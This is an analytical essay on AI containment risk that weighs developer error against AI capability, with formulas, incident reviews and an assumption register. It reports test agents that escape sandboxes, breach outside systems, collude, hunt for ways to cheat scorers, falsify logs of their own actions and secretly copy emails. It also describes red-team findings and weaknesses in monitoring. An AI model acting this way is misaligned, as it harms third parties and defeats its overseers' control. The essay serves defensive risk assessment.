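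Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. He still thought the scenarios were too far-fetched to count as ordinary safety engineering, and he argued that the complexity that makes a system hard to test would also make superintelligence hard to build. That objection is fair when applied to an all-powerful machine, but weak when applied to a coding agent that needs to find only one wrong setting. Russell did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings and strong restrictions. He and Pinker disagreed less about what would happen than about whether discussing the worst cases helps to prevent them.

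A sensible developer can make the mistake a scenario requires. If its engineers set up 200 test environments a year, each with 50 settings, and get one setting in every 1,000 wrong, they will make about 10 errors a year.

AI developers also get better feedback on their models than on their safeguards. A mistake in training often produces a visibly worse model, whereas a wrong setting in a safeguard may have no visible effect until something exploits it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters, warns that organisations focused on new features and technical performance may neglect weak signals of growing risk. A company can therefore be excellent at building models but mediocre at containing them.

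Things can also go wrong during testing. OpenAI was testing its unreleased model, as Pinker would have wanted it to, when the model reached outside systems. Pinker is right that a scenario needs a special explanation if nobody in it tests anything, but it doesn't need one if a capable developer tests its system badly.

### Brilliant machines that make elementary mistakes

Pinker's point about the AI system depends partly on what "intelligence" means. He includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and to understand what a speaker intended, so by his definition a machine that floods a town to control the water level isn't intelligent. Russell uses the word to mean the ability to achieve whatever objective the machine has. In his article, he argues that such a machine might know it was causing problems for people, but would have no reason to avoid those problems if its objective didn't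 account for them.

Adding more goals doesn't necessarily help. In the debate, Russell argued that any list of goals still amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, and people will always forget to include something. Nobody lists the colour of the sky among the things they value, though many would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. A powerful optimiser would typically push anything missing from the list to an extreme if that improved its score on the listed goals.

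Current AI systems also combine great skill with odd mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes systems that are better than people in some areas and worse in others, and that can show superhuman insight and make surprising errors within the same area. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra could carry out a complicated attack but sometimes treated an automated reply as permission. An analyst can therefore assume high capability and poor judgement in the same system if there is evidence for each.

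Pinker has a better case against assuming that the machine can do anything. He points out that an intelligent system has to learn about the world by interacting with it, and that thinking faster does not speed up physical processes. A scenario in which an AI system takes over a company's network needs much less support than one in which it learns to rearrange matter.

Pinker's own assumptions about AI are also out of date. In 2019 he described AI systems as limited to well-defined problems with enormous training sets and no need for step-by-step reasoning. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), he admitted that large neural networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do, though he still rejected the idea of a general-purpose intelligence. Someone who repeats his 2019 argument now should keep the reasoning about people separate from the description of AI,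 which no longer fits a coding agent.

### Competent defenders and brilliant adversaries

Unlike Pinker, who sees scenarios full of fools, Kendiukhov argues in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) that they contain too few fools. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. In well-known takeover stories such as *AI 2027*, the AI system usually wins by hiding its intentions, getting people to do what it can't do itself and running many copies of itself. Kendiukhov thinks the system has to be this capable because the writers assume that the people resisting it are at least somewhat functional.

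Such stories can help persuade a reader who doubts that AI could defeat competent people. They don't address whether a moderately capable system could do catastrophic harm to a society that responds badly. The AI wouldn't need to outwit anyone in the scenarios Kendiukhov wants to see more of. For example, a company might refuse to use a safety technique because it raises costs by 2 per cent, or a government might order a company to turn off a safety filter that is hurting the company's competitiveness.

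Kendiukhov's evidence includes two incidents at Meta. In the first, a director of alignment connected an agent to her email, and it deleted messages despite her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer and halted it by hand. The failed assumption was that a user could interrupt the agent from anywhere. In the second, an internal agent posted an answer without approval, and an employee acted on the bad advice, briefly exposing data to staff who weren't authorized to see it. The failed assumption was that someone would check the agent's answer before anyone relied on it.

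These incidents are good evidence that capable companies make basic mistakes, but they don't show how often they make them, because Kendiukhov chose the incidents for being striking. Kendiukhov also claims that low-competence scenarios are neglected and that their probability isn't negligible, which is weaker than claiming they are the most likely.

One reader doubted that such failures could be existential, because a disaster large enough to kill everyone seems much less likely without a system that rapidly improves itself. AI research also depends on working chip factories, laboratories and many other things, so a serious but survivable disaster might stop further progress. This reader imagined an internet so full of scams and insecure code that people largely went back to paper. That would be terrible, but it would leave few people able to develop more advanced AI.

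Others questioned whether existing scenarios assume competence. One pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, does not regard the US government in it as competent. The reply was that many scenarios include incompetence, but not enough of it. Another reader suggested that different expectations about organisations explain much of the disagreement over how hard it will be to make AI safe. For example, two people may agree that a safeguard would work but disagree about whether anyone will install it properly.

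The dispute about extinction matters very little for the company in the running example. Its limit is a 1 per cent chance of a serious incident in a year, and a moderately capable agent with one open network connection could cause such an incident. The company's threat model should therefore include at least one scenario in which the agent is no more capable than its trials suggest and the company makes several ordinary mistakes. If the company tests its safeguards only against a brilliant adversary, it may spend its money on exotic defences and miss the checks that would stop a much weaker adversary.

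### Safety arguments that trust the developer

A scenario writer can invent a careless developer, but a developer that writes its own safety argument has an obvious reason not to describe itself as careless. Feakins and colleagues observe that alignment safety cases, which argue that an AI system won't act against its developers' intentions, borrow their name and basic method from safety-critical industries but differ considerably from long-established practice there. If a safety case concentrates on what the model can and will do, the quality of the developer's own work may be assumed rather than tested.

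Anthropic's reports on sabotage by its models are a useful case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would take misaligned actions on their own and so contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed the report. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, sample data from its alignment assessments, and the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold.

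Some assumptions were harder for an outsider to examine. Early in the review, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions METR expected to rely on in its assessment, but METR could not publish the answers. For the later review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own measurements of the model's capabilities and non-public evidence from Anthropic. An outside evaluator that doubts the developer's figures can measure the model again, but it can't easily repeat a year of the developer's internal work to see whether staff followed the procedures.

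These reports do consider the developer. The argument in the Opus 4.6 report includes security and monitoring safeguards, and both METR and an internal Anthropic team reviewed the pilot report. The stronger complaint is about the standard of evidence. Anthropic's accidental training on chains of thought shows that a company can answer a checklist honestly and still be wrong, because staff can't report an error they haven't noticed.

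### When unequal treatment is reasonable

Sometimes the research question determines what to assume about the developer or the AI. Buck Shlegeris answered a complaint that AI safety researchers neglect developers who take no precautions. He said that his own research was mostly about techniques a developer could use to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, so he had to imagine a developer that was trying to reduce it, because otherwise nobody would use the techniques. He distinguished how seriously researchers take careless developers from how much of their technical work is about them, and he wasn't predicting that every developer would be careful.

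This is a good reason as long as the result is treated as conditional on the assumption behind it. Suppose research shows that a monitoring system catches 95 per cent of unauthorised actions when engineers install it correctly. If the company installs it correctly only 80 per cent of the time, and a badly installed monitor catches nothing, the overall detection rate is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. The share of actions missed rises from 5 to 24 per cent. An analyst who uses 95 per cent in a risk estimate has assumed perfect installation without saying so.

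Unequal evidence can also justify values that look lopsided. The company has rechecked many of its past settings, so its cautious error rate is only four times its best estimate. It knows much less about the new model, whose find rate could be 0.09 or 0.93 depending on which outside test it resembles. A cautious value for the new model will therefore be about ten times the lower estimate. The company is applying the same degree of caution to both, and the gap is wider for the new model only because the evidence is weaker. Better trials should narrow that gap, so the company shouldn't keep the larger allowance out of habit.

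A third reason is that some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the harm grows in proportion to the size of the error, and underestimating a quantity does 19 times as much harm as overestimating it by the same amount. The best value to plan for is then the 95th percentile, because 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95. If underestimating does only three times as much harm, the best value is the 75th percentile.

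The company can treat two assumptions differently because one is more dangerous to get wrong, but only when each assumption leads to its own decision. For example, it might use the find rate to decide whether the agent gets network access, where a mistake could be irreversible, and the error rate to decide how many engineers should check the settings, where a mistake is easy to correct. If the company instead multiplies the two rates to get one risk, this justification no longer holds, because doubling either rate doubles the result.

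### What a mixture of strict and generous assumptions produces

Strict assumptions about the AI system and generous ones about the developer may roughly cancel out, depending on which side is more uncertain.

Suppose the risk is the product of an AI factor and a developer factor, which are independent and lognormal. Let σ_A and σ_D be the standard deviations of their natural logarithms. If the analyst sets the AI factor at its 95th percentile and the developer factor at its 5th, the product lies

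z = 1.645 × (σ_A − σ_D) / √(σ_A² + σ_D²)

standard deviations from its median on the logarithmic scale. With equal spreads, z is 0 and the product is only the median. The analyst could truthfully describe the treatment of the AI system as conservative, yet the real risk would be as likely to lie above the estimate as below it.

If σ_A is 0.5 and σ_D is 1.5, the developer is the more uncertain side. Then z = −1.645 / 1.58, or about −1.04, which puts the estimate near the 15th percentile, so the real risk has an 85 per cent chance of being higher than the estimate.

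The table illustrates this with example numbers. The developer factor is the number of errors per year that matter, and the AI factor is the chance that the agent finds and uses each one. Both have a median of 0.1.

| AI factor | Developer factor | Incidents per year | Percentile of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile (0.23) | 5th percentile (0.0085) | 0.002 | 15th |
| 95th percentile (0.23) | Median (0.1) | 0.023 | 70th |
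| 5th percentile (0.044) | 95th percentile (1.18) | 0.052 | 85th |

The middle row may be the most common, since an analyst can easily combine a pessimistic view of the AI system with an ordinary view of the company. Its estimate is too low for a decision that depends on expected harm, even though it looks cautious at the 70th percentile. The lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, which raises the average to about 0.035 incidents a year, above the estimate.

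For its current agent, the company's cautious error rate is four times its best estimate and its cautious find rate is three times its best estimate, so the spreads are similar. Combining the cautious find rate with an equally generous error rate, a quarter of the best estimate, would put the result at about the 39th percentile. For the new model, the agent's side is more uncertain, so generous assumptions about the agent would distort the estimate more than generous assumptions about the engineers.

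### A four-part check

An analyst can check for imbalance by pairing each assumption about the developer with the assumption about the AI system that it works with, and asking four questions.

| Test | Question | A pair that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same degree of caution | Are both values at about the same percentile of their ranges? | The agent at its 95th percentile and the engineers at their median |
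| Same standard of evidence | Would this evidence be good enough if it were about the other side? | A clean record counts as proof for the engineers but not for the agent |
| Same date | Do both assumptions describe the same period? | This year's model and last year's drills |
| One possible world | Could both assumptions be true together? | An agent too weak to notice a wrong setting but skilled enough to check all 50 |

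If a pair fails, the analyst should either change one of the assumptions or write down why the difference is reasonable. The last question also applies across documents. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist question for developers about whether the assumptions in their separate safety cases are compatible.

The company's estimate of 2.7 per cent for the new model relies partly on out-of-date evidence. It combines a find rate of 1 for the new agent with a 10 per cent chance that staff fail to stop it, but the 10 per cent comes from drills with the old agent. The new agent may work faster or leave fewer signs. If the company returns to its earlier, cautious value of 60 per cent until it has repeated the drills, the estimated risk becomes 0.60 × 1 × 0.60 × 0.45, or about 16 per cent.

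In one of Kendiukhov's scenarios, AI systems slightly above human level help human sympathisers develop a dangerous virus. The research is slow and partly public, but no one who cares has the power to act, because those in power are busy, unconvinced or involved. The scenario assumes close to the worst case for human institutions but is fairly moderate about AI, so it fails the check on caution. Exploring a case that others have neglected is a good reason for this imbalance, but it would not justify using the scenario as a forecast.

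The scenario supports its view of people with real incidents but offers none to show that AI systems of this kind would pursue such a project. It also pairs past incidents with future AI systems, and institutions may learn something in between. One reader hoped that a damaging near miss would make organisations much more careful. The scenario can pass the last test only if society is careless enough to ignore the virus but still competent enough to keep producing chips and training models. That is possible if people can be good at building technology but bad at keeping it safe, though it becomes harder to believe as the incompetence spreads.

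Anthropic's pilot report handles dates better, at least for the models it names. Bowman and colleagues describe the risk from models in use in the summer of 2025, so the relevant safeguards are the ones the company had then. They also argue that the assessment extends to future models within a stated scope. For those models, a reviewer would need to check that the safeguards and the people running them had not changed for the worse. In 2026, METR made this kind of comparison easier by reviewing two dated versions of the Opus 4.6 report and describing how its reviews differed.

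The report concludes that the risk is "very low, but not fully negligible". A reviewer can't tell from this whether Anthropic was equally cautious about the model and about itself. It might have used a pessimistic value for the model's abilities and an average one for its own reliability. The evidence is also uneven, since METR could measure the models itself but had to rely on Anthropic to confirm some of the other assumptions. Having someone outside the team check a random sample of past work would narrow this gap in the evidence.

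To apply the last test, a reviewer could ask whether staff use the same model to write or check any of the safeguards in the argument. If they do, the argument can't depend on the model being both skilled enough to maintain those safeguards and too limited to find their weaknesses.

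## Combining developer error and AI capability in one estimate

The company can estimate its error rate without knowing anything about the agent, but it needs to know what the agent will do with the errors to judge how much they matter. Suppose that 1 setting in 100 is wrong. A program that relies on one setting chosen at random, for example to open a single network connection, has a 1 per cent chance of encountering an error. With the same error rate, an agent that tries all 50 settings has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one.

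Likewise, an agent that can find any wrong setting gains nothing from this skill if all the settings are right. In 2026, several organisations that test AI systems discovered that they had been wrong about both developer error and AI capability at the same time.

### Assumptions that failed in 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's August technical report describes how agents running on these models got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

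OpenAI had assumed that the agents were isolated from one another as well as from the internet. Each ran in its own container, but they all got software packages from the same internal service, and many had the same credential for it by design. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

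The assumption that OpenAI would act on warnings also failed. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to a similar exchange, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the package service. It shut the service down, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's report as showing that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Part of the problem was that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages were.

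The mistaken assumption about the AI agents was that each would work alone and stop when it could get no further within the rules. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified, and METR found that these agents searched widely for ways to cheat. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check. A threat model in which agents break rules only when doing so would actually help them would have missed this attack.

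METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, so some details may be wrong.

The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the package software, not through a wrong setting. The company in the running example could face the same problem even with all 50 settings right, so it should also allow for flaws in the software its test environment relies on.

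After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations.

Anthropic had assumed that the test environment, which came from the evaluation company Irregular, had no internet connection. It did have one because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed. The assumption that the models could tell a real target from a simulated one also failed. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*,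 an employee of a security company argues that instructions cannot make up for weaknesses in the infrastructure.

These incidents reverse the usual concern about evaluation awareness, because the models mistook real systems for a test and were less careful as a result. The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped. Anthropic finds this pattern encouraging but warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish a trend.

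Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but an analyst shouldn't use this figure as the chance that a model will exploit an open connection. Anthropic searched runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and many may have had no open connection. The search was also incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

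AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident during a test in the same month. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access to download tools, so no network setting was wrong. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew. It had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed clearly necessary for models trained to behave well. Checking the network settings would not have helped, since they worked as AISI intended. The company therefore also needs a way to notice when a decision itself has become wrong, which its error rate does not measure.

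The models in AISI's test also took unsanctioned actions at very different rates. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 per cent).

### When people do the searching

In all these incidents, a capable system looked for a way to finish its task. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly the opposite situation, in which the agents showed little initiative but had very weak protections. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights are public. Each had its own virtual machine, a mailbox and access to a chat server. They could run any command, use tools without restriction and rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents fail, and the paper documents eleven cases.

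One agent refused when someone other than its owner asked directly for a Social Security number, but forwarded the whole email containing the number when asked for the email. Another agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 email records. Separately, the same agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret that a non-owner had told it, but the message remained in the mailbox on the provider's server.

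Two assumptions failed. The first, on the developer's side, was that the agents would serve only their owners, which no safeguard enforced. The second, on the AI side, was that an agent would understand the consequences of a request, even one that sounded harmless.

The agents rarely acted without instructions and often got stuck, so people chose the aim and did most of the searching. An agent's lack of initiative is therefore little protection if the agent accepts requests from almost anyone. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates, because one example is enough to prove a weakness exists. Twenty people were deliberately looking for failures, so the eleven cases can't be used to estimate how often such agents would fail in ordinary use.

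An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was responsible for Anthropic's January incident, in a test where it had been told to break into a system. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* that also ran on Claude Opus 4.6 mostly waited for instructions. The versions and safeguards differed, but the contrast suggests that a model's task can matter as much as its general character.

### A formula for both sides

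A simple formula can combine the two sides for the company in the running example. It is an illustration and not an established method.

For the agent to get past a particular safeguard, the setting has to be wrong, which has probability *q*, and the agent has to find and use the error, which has probability *s*. The chance of both is *qs*, so the chance that this setting stops the agent is 1 − *qs*. If the settings are independent, the chance that all *k* of them stop it is (1 − *qs*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one fails to stop it is 1 minus this number. Finally, the agent has to try, which has probability *p*. The chance that the agent gets past the safeguards is therefore

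*P* = *p* × [1 − (1 − *qs*)ᵏ]

The table uses *k* = 50 because the company wants to know the chance of any unauthorised action that correct settings would have prevented. If the company only wants to know the chance that the agent will get out of the environment, *k* is 11, the number of settings that could let it out.

| Error rate (*q*) | Find rate (*s*) | Chance if the agent always tries (*p* = 1) | Chance if it tries 5% of the time (*p* = 0.05) |
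|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.9% | 0.24% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 39.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.48% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 63.6% | 3.2% |

With *p* = 1, doubling the error rate from 0.01 to 0.02 adds about 5 percentage points to the risk from the weaker agent and 24 points to the risk from the stronger one. So a company that knows its engineers have become less careful needs an assumption about the agent to estimate how much risk this adds.

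The formula also shows how much more careful the company would need to be with a more capable agent. The risk depends on *q* and *s* only through their product, so if the find rate rises from 0.1 to 1, the company's error rate has to fall from 0.02 to 0.002 to keep the risk the same. An error rate of 0.002 is twice the basic rate for simple actions in the nuclear method, so engineers who copy from a finished list without rushing may be able to achieve it, but probably not in the week before a launch.

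### What counts as trying

In the formula, *p* should be the chance that the agent looks for a way past a limit for any reason, including because a person asks it to. This definition avoids the suggestion in the word "tries" that the agent wants to escape. In the July incidents, the agents crossed boundaries to finish their tasks, and the published accounts can be explained without assuming any other aim.

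This makes the developer partly responsible for *p*. The creators of the test that OpenAI was running estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to complete as specified, and METR found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Suppose that the company gives its agent 1,000 tasks in a year, that 2 per cent of them are impossible, and that the agent looks for an unauthorised route in 5 per cent of those. The chance of this happening is 1 in 1,000 on any one task, but the chance of it happening at least once in the year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the engineers halve the number of impossible tasks, the yearly chance falls to about 39 per cent without any change to the agent.

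Better tasks would not remove the problem completely. In AISI's test, errors in the instructions led some agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, but others took unsanctioned actions even though they had what they needed.

The Hugging Face breach gives very different values of *p* depending on which agents an analyst counts. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of the total. They were 58 per cent of the agents that exchanged messages. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined the attack. The lowest figure is the most suitable for an agent starting a task alone, but it would badly underestimate *p* for an agent that others had told about a possible route.

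The company also has to decide when an attempt begins. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a later case in which an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. A company that counts only completed actions would not record this case. Counting it as an attempt makes more sense for estimating *p*, because the agent had already taken a step its task did not call for.

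Including *p* in the formula could also lead the company to count the agent's restraint twice. The agent's find rate of 0.1 already includes its willingness to use an error, because it is the product of a 0.5 chance of finding one and a 0.2 chance of using it. The company can keep *s* = 0.1 and set *p* to 1, which gives a risk of 9.5 per cent when *q* is 0.02. Or it can apply willingness once to the whole period, with *p* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.5, which gives 7.9 per cent. Using *p* = 0.2 with *s* = 0.1 would give 1.9 per cent, which is much too low.

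### Common-cause failure

Companies rarely rely on a single safeguard. Suppose this company has three layers of protection, each of which fails 5 per cent of the time: network isolation, limits on which passwords the agent can use, and staff who watch the log. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.0125 per cent of the time (0.05³).

Suppose instead that a tenth of the failures have a shared cause that disables every layer, such as an engineer loading the wrong configuration for the whole environment. This alone makes all three fail together 0.5 per cent of the time, 40 times as often as if all failures were independent. The remaining failures, which are independent, add less than 0.01 percentage points. The figure of a tenth is only an illustration, but even a small overlap can account for most of the risk. A fourth layer exposed to the same cause would hardly reduce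 the risk, whereas cutting the shared part from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce it to about 0.06 per cent.

Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure, which had left isolation controls misconfigured. Because all four developers depended on the same supplier, their clean records before the disclosures gave outsiders less reason to trust this kind of test than four independent records would have.

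The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular also weakened two safeguards at once. It left the internet connection open, and it made Anthropic's instructions to the models false, which gave the models less reason to hold back when they reached real systems.

An agent can also make one failure lead to another. Suppose the first layer fails 5 per cent of the time, but an agent that gets past it gains access that raises the failure rate of the second layer to 20 per cent and of the third to 50 per cent. All three then fail 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 of the time, or 0.5 per cent, even though the layers share no engineering mistake. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and staff who rely on such a record are not an independent layer. METR found clear signs of falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all in small-scale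 tests of the technique.

OpenAI now recommends that organisations use several overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack, and expect models to attack those controls. The company in the running example could start by checking, for each pair of controls, whether a single person, password, supplier or piece of software could disable both.

### Where the formula breaks down

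The formula assumes that errors occur independently. If they instead come in groups of five, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one error falls from 64 to 18 per cent, and so does the risk from an agent that finds every error. For the weaker agent, with *s* = 0.1, grouping lowers the risk only from 9.5 to 7.9 per cent, because the agent has five chances to notice an error in each group. Grouping therefore reduces the strong agent's advantage in this calculation.

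Separate sessions of the agent are not independent either, because they all run in an environment with the same settings. With *q* = 0.01, *s* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.05, a single session has a 0.24 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards. If 100 sessions each search separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 per cent. More sessions would raise this chance, but never above 39.5 per cent, which is the chance that there is any error to find. Sessions that share discoveries approach this limit sooner. They may also exceed it, since METR concluded that the agents in the July incident achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone.

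The assumption of a constant error rate is also unrealistic. Suppose *q* is 0.001 in calm weeks and 0.039 in rushed ones, and the two are equally common. The average is 0.02, but with *s* = 1 the risk is about 5 per cent in a calm week and 86 per cent in a rushed one. The company should use the rate for the week in which it sets up the environment. Even an environment that starts out correct can get worse. OpenAI notes that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to create a gap.

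Agents can change the environment too. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. In AISI's test, later agents used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left. After any incident, the company should therefore rebuild its test environment from a clean copy, as well as correcting the setting that failed.

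The find rate may also rise after a failure. The agents that found a new way to exchange messages in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was in use. OpenAI does not say how much this contributed, but a model trained in a faulty environment may learn to look for the same kind of fault later.

The formula also leaves out detection, so it gives the chance that the agent gets through if nobody stops it. How much detection lowers the risk depends on whether staff act before the agent does harm. If each could happen at any moment with a constant probability, the chance that the agent gets there first is

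staff's average time / (staff's average time + agent's average time)

If the agent needs one day on average and the staff need three, the agent finishes first 75 per cent of the time. Cutting the staff's average to eight hours lowers this to 25 per cent.

AISI's response shows why response time should be measured from the agent's first unauthorised action. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the alert came on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began on 25 July. It came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, a week after the last serious activity at Hugging Face. Anthropic's earliest incident remained undiscovered for about seven months, compared with weeks for OpenAI's Medicare case.

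For detection to work, staff must also act on what they notice. OpenAI's staff noticed the message board in June but allowed the test to continue. The company in the running example should therefore measure how long its staff take to stop the agent, and decide before the test who can stop it without asking permission.

### Which input most needs better evidence

The company's decision about its new model is a good way to compare the inputs. The company will accept at most a 1 per cent chance of a serious incident in the first year. For the 11 settings that could let the agent out, it multiplies *P* by the chance that staff fail to stop the agent and by the chance that serious damage follows. With a cautious value for every input, the result is about 16 per cent. The table shows how that result would change if the company had good evidence for replacing one cautious value at a time with a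 more favourable one.

| Input | Cautious value | Favourable value | Risk if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent tries (*p*) | 1 | 0.09 | 1.5% |
| Chance that staff fail to stop it | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.7% |
| Error rate per setting (*q*) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 5.4% |
| Chance that serious damage follows | 0.45 | 0.15 | 5.4% |
| Find rate when the agent tries (*s*) | 1 | 0.5 | 9.8% |

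The company most needs better evidence about the chance that the agent tries, because this chance affects the risk most and is the one the company knows least about. The favourable value of 0.09 relies on OpenAI's own tests. The value of 0.93, based on AISI's simulation, would leave the risk at about 15 per cent.

The find rate matters least here. With a cautious error rate, the expected number of errors among the 11 settings is 0.88, and an agent that misses half of them still has a good chance of finding at least one. More tests of the new model's hacking ability would therefore help little with this decision, although they may be the easiest tests to obtain.

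Good evidence about *p* would take a lot of work to gather. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below 0.09, the company would need about 32 trials without an attempt, each covering as much work as the estimate does. The trials should include tasks that the agent can't complete within the rules, since those are most likely to reveal the problem. Even then, the result would be weak evidence if the agent recognised the trials as tests.

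The company may be able to decide without this evidence. If a new sample of settings confirms an error rate of 0.02, and drills with the new agent show that staff fail to stop it no more than 10 per cent of the time, the estimated risk is at most 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.45, or 0.9 per cent. This is just under the limit, even if the agent always tries and finds every error. The company should start with the sample and the drills, which it can do itself, and pay for long trials of the agent's behaviour only if the results are worse than these.

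The estimated risk is only just below the limit, so the calculation depends on the two results also holding when the team is busy. If a deadline raises both the error rate, to 0.08, and the chance that staff fail to stop the agent, to 60 per cent, the risk returns to 16 per cent. The company should run at least some of the drills, and sample the settings, in the same week that its engineers are setting up a test under pressure.

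## Writing the assumptions down and having them reviewed

Suppose the new sample of settings and the drills with the new agent turn out as well as the company hoped, and the estimated risk is 0.9 per cent. A manager who sees only that figure can't tell what it relies on, and won't notice when some of the evidence goes out of date. The company needs a written record of its assumptions, and someone outside the team needs to check it for mistakes.

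### An assumption register

An assumption register is a table that lists each assumption with its evidence, degree of caution, owner and the conditions for revising it. This one supports the decision to let the new model work on live code. The fifth column gives the estimated risk of a serious incident in the first year if that assumption alone is wrong.

| Assumption | Degree of caution | Evidence | Owner | Risk if it is false | Revise when |
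|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 11 of the 50 settings could let the agent out | Best estimate | Two engineers made separate lists and chose the same 11 | Security lead | 1.5%, if there are really 20 | Anyone changes the environment |
| Each setting has a 2% chance of being wrong | Best estimate | A recheck of 500 past settings and a new sample | Head of the team that enters the settings | 2.7%, if the rate is 8% | A deadline moves forward or a check finds an error |
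| The isolation software has no flaw that the agent could use | Optimistic | The supplier's security updates | Infrastructure lead | 4.5%, if the agent finds a flaw | The supplier reports a flaw or the model changes |
| The agent always looks for a way out and finds every wrong setting | Maximum | None needed | Evaluation lead | No higher than the estimate | Long trials support a lower value |
| Staff fail to stop the agent at most 10% of the time | Cautious | 29 drills on ordinary shifts without a failure | On-call manager | 5.4%, if they fail 60% of the time | The rota, the alerts or the model changes |
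| Serious damage follows 45% of the time if staff fail | Cautious | Engineers' judgement | Head of engineering | 2.0%, if it always follows | The agent gets access to another system |

A trigger for revision should be an event that the owner will notice. "If circumstances change" is too vague, because circumstances change every week and nobody would reopen the analysis each time.

The assumption about the isolation software is the weakest. The company's formula counts only wrong settings and leaves out flaws in the software itself, even though OpenAI's agents got out through a software flaw in July. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the new agent can find and use such a flaw, the total risk rises from 0.9 to about 1.1 per cent, which is over the limit. The company would have to show that this chance is below about 3 per cent. It could easily have missed this weakness if nobody had needed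 to fill in the evidence column.

The company's original test isn't in the register. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state what claim the test setup was designed to support. The clean log from several hundred tasks was meant to show that the agent behaves well. In the register, the company assumes that the agent behaves as badly as possible, so the log supports none of the six assumptions. If the company later wants to use a lower value for the agent, it will need evidence from the new model.

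### Plans that need everything to go right

Suppose a plan works only if eight independent conditions all hold, and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure that all eight hold, the company would have to be about 98.7 per cent sure of each one.

The conditions may not be independent. If they all depend on the team not being rushed, they could hold or fail together, and the chance that they all hold could be as high as 90 per cent. If no two ever fail at the same time, that chance is only 20 per cent.

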